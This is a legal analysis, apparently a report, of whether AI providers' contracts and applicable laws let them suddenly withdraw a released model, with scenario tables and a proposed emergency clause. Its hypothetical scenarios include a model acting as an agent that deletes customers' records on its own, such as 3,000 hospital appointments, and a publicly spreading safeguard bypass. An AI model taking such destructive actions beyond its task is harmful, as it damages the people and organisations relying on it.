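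The company probably has the better case, because a tribunal would be reluctant to make it pay for capacity that AWS had stopped supplying. But the customer agreement requires payment "without setoff or counterclaim", so AWS could demand payment before the dispute is resolved. The company should have asked for a sentence in its order saying that the commitment ends or moves to another model if the original model becomes unavailable.

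Microsoft's customers already have some of that protection. Microsoft treats reserved capacity as "model-agnostic", so a company that lost the OpenAI model it chose could still use its $200,000 of capacity for another. The company would have to switch models itself, because Microsoft doesn't automatically upgrade reserved deployments.

AWS doesn't currently offer its Reserved tier for GPT-6 Astra, so the question of whether customers must keep paying for reserved capacity after the model becomes unavailable doesn't arise yet. A customer that pays only for what it uses incurs no further charges once the model is unavailable.

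### Weights that anyone can download

If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run copies on their own machines without connecting to the developer's servers.

Meta's Llama 4 is available as a download and through cloud platforms. AWS will stop serving it on Bedrock on 30 March 2027, and requests will then fail. A company that downloaded Llama 4 from Meta can keep using it after that date without changing anything.

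The licence that Meta published with Llama 4 in April 2025 lets Meta terminate a user's rights if the user breaches any of its terms. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta has no general right to terminate if it discovers that the model is dangerous, so a user who has followed the terms may keep using the model.

Even where Meta can terminate a licence, it can only demand that the licensee delete the model. A fraud gang that used Llama 4 to write convincing fake bank emails, for example, would breach Meta's acceptable use policy, and Meta could end its licence by letter if it knew where to send one. The files would stay on the gang's computers and work as before. To enforce deletion, Meta would have to identify the gang, sue it in a country where a court could act, and prove that no copies remained. It would have to do the same for anyone to whom the gang had passed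 the model.

Termination is most effective against respectable businesses, which are the users least likely to do harm. A bank that received the same letter would probably delete the model, because it has assets to lose, regulators to answer to and staff who might report it.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable copyright licence to users who meet its conditions. If OpenAI found a serious danger in one of these models, it could take down its own copy and ask other sites to do the same, but it couldn't use the licence to make law-abiding users stop using the model. The same applies to AWS, which sells gpt-oss on Bedrock itself and refers customers to OpenAI's licence. OpenAI would have to ask AWS to stop, unless a private agreement gave OpenAI a stronger right.

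## Legal limits on using these rights

A clause that plainly lets a provider cut off a customer is still subject to legal limits, most of which depend on the law that governs the contract. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and Anthropic's terms are both governed by California law for most customers, and by Irish law for those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Some European and Australian regulations apply regardless of the contract's choice of law.

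None of these rules clearly forbids an emergency withdrawal.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Effect on an emergency withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| California's duty of good faith | Customers under California law | None if the danger is real; damages if safety was a pretext |
| California Civil Code, section 1668 | Customers under California law | Changes who pays, mainly after fraud or deliberate injury |
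| Irish law on exclusion clauses | Most European customers | Rarely changes who pays |
| UK Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 | Few customers of foreign providers | Changes who pays, if it applies |
| EU Data Act | EU customers of cloud services | Might delay it for a customer that is already switching |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | EU banks, insurers and other financial firms | Might delay it if the contract includes a transition period |
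| Australia's CPS 230 | Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | None; the customer must prepare for it |

### Good faith in California

California law reads a duty of good faith and fair dealing into every contract. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), the leading case on discretionary powers, the California Supreme Court explained that a party with discretionary power over another must use it in good faith. A party that acts honestly can still breach this duty by acting unreasonably.

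In one case, a commercial tenant asked to sublet its premises. The lease allowed the landlord to end the lease instead and deal directly with the proposed subtenant, and the landlord did so because rents had risen. The court ruled for the landlord and said it knew of no reported case in which the duty of good faith had stopped a party from doing what its contract expressly permitted.

A lower court tried to reconcile these two principles in a dispute over the singer Tom Waits's early recordings. The contract let Warner Communications market the recordings or "at our election refrain". Warner wouldn't license four songs for an album unless Waits approved, and he refused. In *Third Story Music, Inc. v. Waits*, Judge Epstein (1995) held that good faith can't override a clear discretionary power unless the contract would otherwise be illusory, meaning that one side had promised nothing. Warner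 had guaranteed minimum payments, so its contract was binding and it could refuse to license the songs.

Epstein also discussed *Gerdlund v. Electronic Dispensers International* (1987), in which a company could dismiss its sales representatives for any reason on thirty days' notice. The appeal court refused to add a good-cause requirement. Anthropic's right to end a standard contract on thirty days' notice looks much the same, so Anthropic could probably use it for purely commercial reasons.

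The duty of good faith adds little to most of Anthropic's grounds for suspension, because they already require a reasonable belief. It also can't create a right that the contract lacks. The court in *Carma* described the duty as protecting the contract's own promises, not a general public interest unconnected with the contract's purpose. If "a risk to" the services doesn't cover danger to the public, Anthropic can't use that ground to suspend access over such a danger, even with good intentions.

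Customers have a better argument when a provider stops offering a model altogether. If Anthropic could remove every Claude model at any moment, its promise of thirty days' notice would be meaningless, and a court might uphold the contract by requiring Anthropic to act in good faith. Removing one of several models wouldn't normally make that promise meaningless.

Good faith can also help a court reconcile conflicting terms. In one case that Epstein described, a television station had the right to erase tapes of a show, but the producer had the right to sell repeats. The appeal court allowed the producer's claim to proceed because good faith might limit the right to erase. A customer could make the same argument if its order form promised a named model until December and OpenAI removed the model in June under its general right to update the services.

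A provider with credible evidence that a model helps people make weapons would satisfy a duty of good faith by withdrawing it. The duty is more useful against a provider that cites safety but really wants the computing capacity for a larger customer. The usual remedy for breach is damages, subject to the contract's limits.

### Fraud and deliberate injury

California Civil Code section 1668 prevents a party from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, its violations of law, or "willful injury to the person or property of another". This matters most to Anthropic's customers, because the liability limits in Anthropic's terms have no exception for deliberate wrongdoing.

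In the leading case, *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025), Justice Liu held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that section 1668 invalidates limits on damages for willful injury as well as complete exclusions, even if two businesses negotiated the limit. New England Country Foods sold barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and paid VanLaw to make it. It alleged that VanLaw had secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it directly to the chain. It claimed $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages, but the contract excluded lost profits.

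The ruling gives customers limited help, because section 1668 doesn't apply to a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. The customer must show that the provider also broke a legal duty separate from the contract. Liu quoted an earlier decision's statement that the law "generally does not distinguish between good and bad motives for breaching a contract".

Most complaints about a withdrawn model would therefore fall outside section 1668, because the customer's case is that the provider promised a service and stopped supplying it. A fraud claim would fall within it. Suppose a provider has decided to retire a model in June but, to win a $2 million order, tells a customer that the model will run until December. The customer could claim that it was tricked into the contract, and the exclusion of lost profits would probably not protect the provider.

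California courts also generally refuse to enforce agreements that remove liability for gross negligence. But a customer that blames a careless launch would again need to show a duty separate from the contract, and California's economic loss rule usually prevents a business from suing for negligence over a broken commercial promise.

### Irish and UK controls on exclusion clauses

Ireland has no general statute that requires exclusion clauses between businesses to be reasonable. The Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 implies a promise that a supplier of services will use due skill, care and diligence, but the supplier can exclude that promise when its customer is another business. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclaim implied warranties. The Act applies a "fair and reasonable" test to some exclusions in sales of goods between businesses, with an exception for international sales,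 but the test is unlikely to matter for API access, which isn't a sale of goods.

Irish courts can still refuse to apply a liability cap if the contract makes an exception. In *ICDL v ECDL* (2012), the Irish Supreme Court upheld a finding that a licensor's breach was grossly negligent, so the licensor couldn't rely on its cap. OpenAI's European customers could cite this case, but Anthropic's couldn't, because its terms make no such exception.

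The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 is much stricter. A business that contracts on its own standard terms can't use them to limit its liability for a breach unless the limit is reasonable. The same test applies to a term that lets the business provide nothing, or something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. The Act could therefore cover clauses on suspension and model changes as well as liability caps. The provider must prove that the term was reasonable when the parties made the contract. A right to withdraw a model because of serious danger would probably be reasonable, but a right to withdraw it for any reason and keep the customer's prepayment might not be.

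However, UK customers on the standard terms have contracts under Irish law, and the Act overrides a choice of foreign law only if the provider imposed that choice wholly or mainly to avoid the Act. Anthropic has another obvious reason to choose Irish law, because it contracts with UK customers through its Irish company. OpenAI's position is slightly weaker because UK customers contract with its American company under its May 2025 agreement, but wanting one law for all of Europe is still a plausible reason.

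A UK bank might try to solve this by negotiating for English law. That may not work either, because the Act's main controls don't apply if English law governs *only* because the parties chose it. Without a choice, the law of the supplier's country normally governs a contract for services. The bank would do better to negotiate the liability terms themselves. (The Act also has an exception for international supply contracts, but that exception concerns goods.)

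### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives customers of "data processing services", which broadly means cloud services, a right to switch providers:

- The contract can't require more than two months' notice to start switching.
- The provider must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, and keep the service running during that time. It can take up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible.
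- The customer must have at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.
- From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching.

This may give a European customer of OpenAI an exit that the standard agreement doesn't. The customer may still have to pay a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, because the Act's ban on switching charges doesn't clearly cover such penalties.

A model API is probably a data processing service, although this is unclear. The definition covers on-demand network access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources", and it includes online software as well as rented servers. This fits API use well, because the customer uses a shared pool of chips over the internet and pays for what it uses. A provider could object that the customer buys answers, has no control over the computers that produce them, and has nothing to move if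 it sends only questions. The customer's argument is stronger if it stores files or fine-tuned models with the provider. The switching rules don't apply to test versions that a provider offers for a limited period, which may exclude some previews.

Even if the Act covers model APIs, its switching rules apply to customers who want to leave and set no minimum notice for retiring a model. They could delay a provider if the customer had already started switching, because the provider must continue the services "under the contract" during the transition. The provider would argue that its right to suspend is also part of the contract.

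The Act also restricts unfair terms that one business imposes on another. A term that allows termination at unreasonably short notice is presumed unfair unless there are serious grounds, which would surely include a real danger to the public. A term that excludes liability for intentional acts or gross negligence is always unfair, which could be a problem for Anthropic. But these rules cover only terms about data access and use, and related duties and remedies. They apply much more clearly to a clause that locks a customer out of its stored files than to one that lets a provider switch off a model.

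A customer in the EU can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, whatever its contract provides about arbitration.

### Banks and insurers

Financial regulators approach the problem from the other side, by requiring the customer to be ready to lose its supplier.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Their technology contracts must allow them to terminate in several situations, including when the supplier shows weaknesses in managing technology risks. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement doesn't include that right, so a bank would have to negotiate it, while Anthropic's customers can terminate at any time.

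The requirements are stricter if the service supports a critical or important function, such as screening payments for fraud. The bank must have a tested exit plan, and its contract must include an "adequate transition period" during which the provider keeps supplying the service. The transition requirement is the rule most likely to delay an emergency withdrawal. If a provider agreed to a six-month transition with no exception for safety, switching the model off overnight could breach the contract. The provider might argue that the transition period applies only when the contract ends, not when it withdraws a single model, so the bank should make sure the clause mentions models.

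DORA places these duties on the bank. If the bank accepts standard terms with no transition period, its regulator can penalise it, but the model provider owes nothing extra. The EU also supervises some suppliers directly as "critical" providers. Its first list, published in November 2025, included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Australia's prudential standard CPS 230, which took effect on 1 July 2025, requires banks, insurers and pension funds to decide how long each critical operation can be down and plan to stay within that limit. Their contracts with important suppliers must let them terminate all or part of the arrangement, and must specify which parts would continue during a force majeure event. Existing supplier contracts had to comply by their next renewal or 1 July 2026, whichever came first. The standard doesn't require a supplier to keep a particular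 model running.

These rules reflect a serious concern about customers losing a model suddenly. A bank that loses its fraud-screening model overnight must either delay payments or let them through with weaker checks, and both can hurt people who don't know the model exists. Providers answer that thirty days' notice also gives criminals thirty days to use a dangerous model and a reason to act quickly.

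A provider could sometimes meet both needs by cutting off the public immediately while letting identified banks continue for a few weeks under closer monitoring. The US government allowed something similar in June 2026, when it let named organisations regain access to Mythos 5 before Fable 5 returned. This approach works if the danger depends on who is using the model, but not if an agent deletes records by itself, because a well-run bank would be as exposed as any other user.

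### Why courts may never interpret these clauses

Both companies' standard terms send most disputes to a single arbitrator. Anthropic's terms place the arbitration in San Francisco for most customers and in Dublin for European ones. OpenAI's allow hearings by phone, by video or in San Francisco unless the parties agree on another place, so a San Francisco arbitrator could apply Irish law to a dispute with a French company. An award binds only the parties, and other customers usually won't see it. Even if one arbitrator defined "Security Emergency" precisely, the next could define it differently.

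The bans on class actions make even private arbitration decisions less likely. If a withdrawal costs 1,000 customers $5,000 each, few would bother to bring a claim alone, though their combined $5 million claim would justify hiring good lawyers and appealing. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the party that starts an arbitration pays all the filing fees, and a party that brings a frivolous claim must also pay the other side's arbitration costs.

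Arbitration can be quicker for customers than a court case, and it is more private, which helps a business that may not want to publicise how much it depends on one supplier. But it puts little pressure on providers to fix unclear wording. It also leaves providers uncertain, because they have no precedent to rely on when they must decide quickly whether to withdraw a model.

Some disputes still reach court. Anthropic's terms leave customers free to seek a court order. Under OpenAI's agreement, if the ban on class claims fails in a way that would allow class arbitration, the whole arbitration section no longer applies. Three other cases involve these companies, though none is about a provider's right to stop serving a business. In *Woodard v. OpenAI*, which followed a cyberattack on the analytics company Mixpanel, OpenAI asked the court to send both consumers and businesses to individual arbitration,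 according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users to arbitrate claims over its cloud deal with OpenAI. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a proposed class action over how Anthropic advertised Claude's usage limits is going ahead in court.

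### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether an AI provider had the right to suspend or terminate a business customer. The closest cases differ in important ways.

In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had suspended the account on 8 April, and the man's former girlfriend sued a day later, fearing that he would use ChatGPT to plan violence. The order suggests that a judge will take danger to third parties seriously, although it concerned an individual's account that OpenAI had already suspended.

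In another case, the customer rather than the provider wanted to end the relationship. When the Trump administration tried to remove Anthropic from US government agencies, the government's lawyer cited a risk of "future sabotage", including changes to the software the government buys. Judge Lin paused the ban and found no "legitimate basis" for what the Justice Department had concluded from Anthropic's firm stance on restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The judge didn't have to decide when a provider may change a model.

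A dispute between Fastcase, a legal publisher, and Alexi, an AI company that used its data, is closer to what a business customer would face. Fastcase ended Alexi's licence over an alleged breach and sued. On 10 December 2025, Alexi asked for an emergency order to restore the relationship while the case continued, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). A company that had lost access to its model would need the same kind of order, because it might close before the case ended. However, Fastcase supplied data rather than a model, and Alexi's request doesn't show how a court would rule.

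The most prominent termination of a business customer has led to no known ruling. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, the coding tool SpaceX had bought, and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI business (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). OpenAI said it was ending supply because it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, since Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

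OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* describes the 76 days' notice as "the maximum notice provided by our contract". It also says OpenAI typically uses custom contracts for large partners, so Cursor probably had negotiated terms. Under the May 2025 standard agreement, OpenAI would have struggled to end the contract for the reason it gave, because the grounds for termination don't include expecting a customer to break the rules.

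## Whether any clause permits emergency withdrawal

With no published ruling on what these clauses mean, the best test is to apply them to specific emergencies. Each of these could lead a provider to switch off a released model for everyone within hours:

1. After release, the provider's own tests show that the model gives serious help with making biological weapons. The provider knows of no misuse.
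2. A working way round the model's safeguards spreads publicly.
3. The model takes harmful actions on its own in customers' systems, such as deleting records.
4. Intruders steal the model's weights.
5. A regulator asks the provider to withdraw the model but issues no order.

The table applies to a generally available model and customers on standard terms. It is based on OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, Anthropic's terms as posted in November 2026 and Google Cloud's rules on discontinuing a service, whose security exception was still in place in April 2026. "Clear" means a clause, in its ordinary meaning, covers immediate withdrawal from every customer. "Arguable" means a tribunal could reasonably decide either way. "Absent" means no clause covers such a withdrawal without a strained reading.

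| Scenario | Provider | Best clause | Strongest objection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons finding | OpenAI | Right to update the services | Removing a model isn't an update | Arguable |
| 1. Weapons finding | Anthropic | Risk to a service | The danger is to the public, not the service | Absent |
| 1. Weapons finding | Google | Security exception to 12 months' notice | "Security" may mean only computer security | Arguable |
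| 2. Public bypass | OpenAI | Right to update; Security Emergency | Most customers aren't using the bypass | Arguable |
| 2. Public bypass | Anthropic | Attack on a service | Tricking a model leaves the service working | Arguable |
| 2. Public bypass | Google | Security exception | A new filter might have been enough | Clear |
| 3. Harmful agent | OpenAI | Security Emergency; right to update | The model did the harm, not the customer | Arguable |
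| 3. Harmful agent | Anthropic | Risk to a service | The risk is to customers' systems | Absent |
| 3. Harmful agent | Google | Security exception | A model's mistake isn't a security problem | Arguable |
| 4. Stolen weights | OpenAI | Right to update | Removing a model isn't an update | Arguable |
| 4. Stolen weights | Anthropic | Attack on a service | The attack ends when the intruders are out | Clear |
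| 4. Stolen weights | Google | Security exception | Switching off the hosted copy doesn't address the theft | Arguable |
| 5. Request, no order | OpenAI | Right to update | Removing a model isn't an update | Arguable |
| 5. Request, no order | Anthropic | Legal prohibition | Supply is still legal | Absent |
| 5. Request, no order | Google | Exception for a similar replacement | The replacement may lack an ability the customer needs | Arguable |

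OpenAI has an arguable right to withdraw a model in every scenario because it can update the services for any reason. But if a tribunal decided that removing a model isn't an update, OpenAI would have no right to withdraw in scenarios 1, 4 and 5, and only a partial right in scenarios 2 and 3.

The partial right in scenario 2 is strong. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", so OpenAI can suspend anyone who uses the bypass. It could also argue that every business's public chatbot is a Security Emergency, because the business can't tell which visitor will paste in the bypass. That argument doesn't apply to an accounting firm whose four employees use the model to tidy spreadsheets.

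Google's position in scenario 2 is better. If its promise of twelve months' notice doesn't cover single models, it owes no contractual notice. If the promise does cover them, the exception applies, because a bypass that is spreading publicly is a material security risk. Google also needs a right to remove the model, and its promise to give notice before discontinuing something implies that right.

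Anthropic's strongest contractual case for withdrawing a model is the theft of its weights. A break-in to copy a model is an "attack on" the service in any ordinary sense. But withdrawal does the least good here, because the thieves can run their own copy. Anthropic might still want to switch the model off for a few days if the intruders could be inside its systems or might have tampered with the model. The thieves could also study the weights to find bypasses that work on the hosted version. Once Anthropic had dealt with those problems, it would have to make reasonable efforts to restore access.

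In scenario 5, no provider has a clear right to withdraw. The main exception is a European Commission request under the AI Act, which works much like an order because a provider can be fined for not complying.

An older contract, OpenAI's 2023 terms, would have covered these scenarios better. Its power to prevent a credible risk of harm to any third party clearly covers the first two and most versions of the third.

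### Anthropic and the weapons finding

Scenario 1 is the most important case for safety because the provider has found the danger before anyone is known to have exploited it. Anthropic's suspension clause fits this case worst, since nobody has attacked anything, no customer has broken a rule and no authority has acted. Anthropic would have to argue that a danger to the public is a risk *to* its service, and the wording does not reasonably support that reading.

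Anthropic's terms provide that the word "or" is "not limiting", but this rule probably doesn't let Anthropic suspend a customer because of public danger, which is not a listed ground. Anthropic could argue that it does, because an "or" joins the grounds for suspension and the list is therefore open. The rule more likely means that several grounds can apply at once. If the list were open, Anthropic could suspend a customer for anything and would have had no reason to write the list.

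Anthropic also promises to comply with all laws that apply to providing the services. It could argue that continuing to sell the model would have been negligent towards potential victims, so stopping was part of keeping that promise. But negligence law mainly makes a company pay for harm it has caused and doesn't usually prohibit a sale in advance. Anthropic might also have been able to take enough care by adding a filter instead.

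Anthropic's better argument is that it promised access to "the Services", not to any particular model, so a customer who can still use the other Claude models is getting what the contract promised. On this view, withdrawing the model breaks no promise, so Anthropic doesn't need the suspension clause or any other right to withdraw it.

A customer could reasonably reply that the suspension clause lets Anthropic cut off "any portion" of the services on certain grounds, which seems pointless if Anthropic could always do so without any grounds. Anthropic could answer that suspension means stopping one customer from using something others can still use, whereas here it has stopped offering the product to everyone.

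Anthropic probably has the stronger argument. Under the customer's reading, Anthropic could never retire an old model without ending its contracts, which neither side can have expected. So although the verdict for scenario 1 is "absent", a customer on standard terms would probably lose a claim. The same reasoning supports Anthropic in scenarios 3 and 5.

If a customer's order form names the model and guarantees it until December, no clause releases Anthropic from that guarantee.

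### OpenAI and the agent that deletes records

Suppose a hospital uses an OpenAI model as an agent to manage its appointments, and the agent deletes 3,000 of them. OpenAI then finds that the model occasionally deletes records in any system where it can edit them. A Security Emergency requires "use of the Services by Customer or a Customer End User", and the hospital would say that it never asked for the deletion.

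OpenAI should win that point because the definition depends on what a use could result in, and the hospital chose to run the agent. OpenAI's November 2026 service terms also make customers "responsible for actions they take" through its agentic features. Being responsible for an action isn't quite the same as performing it, but the provision makes it hard for the hospital to treat the agent as an unrelated third party.

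Whether the clause covers this kind of harm is less clear. The definition lists a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement, "or liability to OpenAI, the Services, or a third party". If the words from "to OpenAI" onward apply to the whole list, harm to the customer itself doesn't count. The 2023 wording gives that reading some support, because it seems to tie both harm and liability to the company, its services or third parties. The hospital's patients are third parties, so OpenAI could rely on the harm to them. But if a company's agent deletes only the company's own marketing drafts, nobody else is harmed, so OpenAI would have to call the fault a "security risk" to rely on the clause.

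A bigger obstacle is that OpenAI wants to withdraw the model from everyone. A translation firm that pastes in text and gets text back, for example, has given the model no access to records, so suspending that firm isn't necessary to prevent deletions. OpenAI must also make reasonable efforts to tailor any suspension narrowly.

The clause therefore gives OpenAI a good basis for switching off the model's ability to use tools, at least for customers whose agents could harm others. That would stop most of the damage while leaving ordinary text answers available. Removing the model completely would again depend on the update clause, so the verdict is "arguable", but OpenAI would seldom need to do that in this scenario.

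### Having the right and affording to use it

A provider with no contractual right to withdraw a model can still be able to afford the damages for withdrawing it. In the earlier example, a customer lost more than $10 million after a sudden withdrawal, but under the standard terms OpenAI would have owed only $300,000 for an ordinary breach and Anthropic little or nothing. The lack of an emergency withdrawal clause, marked "Absent" in the table, is therefore no reason to leave a dangerous model running.

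The cost of withdrawing a model in breach of contract depends mostly on a few negotiated contracts. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers on standard terms, each of whom could prove $2,000 of recoverable loss, and 20 large customers whose order forms guarantee the model until December and promise each of them $5 million if it is withdrawn earlier. If withdrawal breached all these contracts and everyone claimed, the provider would owe $20 million to the 10,000 and $100 million to the 20. Most of the small customers wouldn't bother to claim, but the large ones probably would. The provider would therefore save much more by negotiating an emergency exception with those 20 than by rewriting its standard terms.

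A valid right to withdraw a model in an emergency would mainly change the customer's position, since the provider could still lose fees and customers. If OpenAI withdraws a model under a valid power to update, the customer must adapt to the change and, if it remains a customer, keep meeting its minimum commitment. But if the withdrawal is a material breach, the customer may be able to leave without the rest of the commitment falling due at once.

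A right to emergency withdrawal also matters when little money is at stake. Without it, a customer that can show a breach could ask a judge to restore access. Even if the judge refused, defending the case could force the provider to disclose details of the danger before it had found a fix. Staff deciding whether to switch a model off will also probably decide faster if their lawyers can point to a clause that allows it.

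### What the safety frameworks promise

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their common elements include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. In scenario 1, the provider discovers after release that a model has probably crossed such a threshold.

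A policy can require new safeguards without committing the provider to withdraw a model until they are ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework effective 8 July, is an example. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as filters, access controls and rewards for people who report bypasses. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. It does not promise in either case to withdraw a released model if the protections fail.

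The policy's firmest commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It makes a similar commitment if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. In other cases Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". The commitments to delay deployment probably don't cover withdrawing a model that is already deployed.

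Pausing deployment could include withdrawing a model that is already on sale. When Anthropic explained an April 2026 revision of the policy, it wrote that it remained free to take measures such as pausing development whenever it considers them appropriate. This freedom under its own policy doesn't release Anthropic from a promise to a customer.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were firmer. Version 2.2 (2025) promised that the company wouldn't train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but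 raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The softer wording weakens a provider's position in a contract dispute. A provider that promised only to consider pausing can't say that it had no choice, whereas one that had publicly bound itself to withdraw a model in defined circumstances could at least argue that customers knew this when they signed.

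Even a firm promise might be no defence, because the standard contracts don't incorporate the frameworks. Anthropic's main terms don't list the Responsible Scaling Policy among the documents that make up the agreement. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement incorporates its service-specific terms, its usage policies and its policy on sharing and publication, but not the Preparedness Framework. The November 2026 service terms don't mention the framework either.

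OpenAI's 2023 terms incorporated "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing", which could well have included a published safety framework. The 2025 agreement dropped that phrase.

OpenAI might try to bring its framework into the agreement through the warranty that its services will match its documentation, a term the agreement defines very loosely. This would be risky because, if the framework counts as documentation, customers could claim a breach of warranty whenever OpenAI failed to follow it, including when OpenAI left a dangerous model running. OpenAI would probably prefer that the framework not count as documentation.

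Google's framework comes from DeepMind, its research arm, but a business that buys Gemini on Google's cloud has its contract with Google Cloud. The framework would change that customer's rights only if the contract incorporated it.

The frameworks don't create a right to withdraw, but they may still help a provider indirectly. If a customer accused Anthropic of inventing a safety reason to save computing power, Anthropic could use its records to show that it had followed a published procedure, which would be good evidence of honesty. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide on any change to deployment plans.

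The same officer must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic could use that review to catch any negotiated promise that would make an emergency withdrawal a breach of contract.

California law could give some framework promises more force. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, requires developers to publish a framework and subjects them to monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in it, according to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this requirement.

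If a provider firmly promised in its SB 53 framework to withdraw a model after a defined finding, it could argue that the law now required withdrawal. OpenAI could then cite the legal ground in its suspension clause, and Anthropic could claim a reasonable belief that the law prohibited supply. A customer would answer that the law penalises a company for breaking its own promise but doesn't prohibit the sale of a model. The provider's argument is decent if the promise is specific and the penalty real, but it fails if the provider promised only to consider withdrawal.

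### A clause that would work

The June 2026 shutdown prompted some proposals for better contracts. In a July broadcast, Terms.Law drew on analysis by the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov to set out seven clauses for businesses that depend on an AI supplier. Tokmakov was considering government orders, but several of the clauses would work just as well after a safety finding.

A contract can define the service by what it does, such as classifying documents, instead of naming a model. The supplier then owes a replacement if the model becomes unavailable. This also helps the supplier, which can withdraw a model without breaching the contract if another can do the job. A related clause lets the supplier substitute a comparable model but sets a minimum standard of quality, so that it can't replace a leading model with one two generations older.

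Tokmakov would also let the customer end the contract and receive a pro rata refund after a set number of days without service, "whatever the cause". Fees would stop once a legally required interruption lasted longer than a stated period.

Another clause lets customers export their prompts, logs and fine-tuning data even during a suspension. In scenario 1, this right must not extend to the fine-tuned model itself, because handing out copies of a dangerous model would defeat the withdrawal.

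The main thing missing from this list is an express right for the provider to act on its own safety finding. The contract needs to define that finding, and a legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June offers a starting point. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute to significant death, injury, or damage". A short clause could combine a similar test with protection for customers:

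> If Provider reasonably finds, in a dated written record, that keeping a Model available creates a material risk of death, serious injury or major damage, Provider may immediately restrict or withdraw it for all customers. Provider will notify Customer as soon as practicable and offer a comparable model if it has one. Fees and commitments for the Model pause during withdrawal. After 14 days' withdrawal, Customer may terminate, in which case it will receive a pro rata refund and owe no further commitment.

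Suppose a software company has committed to paying $90,000 a month for one model until December, and has paid for April in advance. On 10 April, the provider's tests show that the model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. Its head of safety signs a record of the finding at 6pm. The provider switches the model off at 6:30pm, emails its customers that evening and offers them an older model.

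The provider clearly has the right to withdraw the model, because it needs neither evidence of misuse nor a government order. From 11 April the customer stops paying for the withdrawn model, though it pays for any use of the older one. If the model is still unavailable on 25 April, the customer can end the contract. It will have had ten days of service, worth $30,000, so it gets $60,000 back and doesn't owe the $720,000 it had committed for May to December.

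The clause would cover a bypass or a harmful agent if the likely damage were serious enough. It would cover stolen weights only if keeping the hosted model running added to the danger. A regulator's request wouldn't be enough unless the regulator's evidence persuaded the provider to make its own finding. This limit is meant to prevent an official from getting a model removed by phone without anyone having to record a reason.

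The wording leaves at least one gap. Many commitments cover all of a provider's models, so it is unclear how much of the committed money is "for the Model". The order form should state what share of that money pauses.

### Objections from both sides

Customers will worry that a provider short of computing power could present a commercial decision as a safety finding. They couldn't easily check, because the details might be too dangerous to share. The clause makes such misuse harder in two ways. The provider must withdraw the model from all customers, so it can't take capacity from a small company and keep selling the same model to a larger one. It must also record its reasons at the time, and an arbitrator could read them in confidence. A customer with bargaining power could ask for an independent expert to review the record within 30 days, which is how long Anthropic gives outside reviewers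 to comment on its risk reports.

A determined provider could still exaggerate a weak finding. But customers on OpenAI's standard terms already face a worse risk, since OpenAI can arguably remove a model without giving a reason and still hold customers to their commitments.

Treating all customers alike has a drawback, because a provider might have good reason to let vetted hospitals or banks keep using a model while it fixes a problem. The parties could add an exception for vetted customers, provided the written record explains why they are safe to serve.

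Providers' lawyers will object to signing a document that describes their product as deadly, because anyone who later sued over a careless launch would want to see it. The concern is fair, but the test results would exist with or without the clause. The contract could state that a withdrawal isn't an admission of fault, although that would bind only the customer. Leaving the model running after reading the same results would look much worse than withdrawing it. In California, a provider may have to tell the state anyway, because SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

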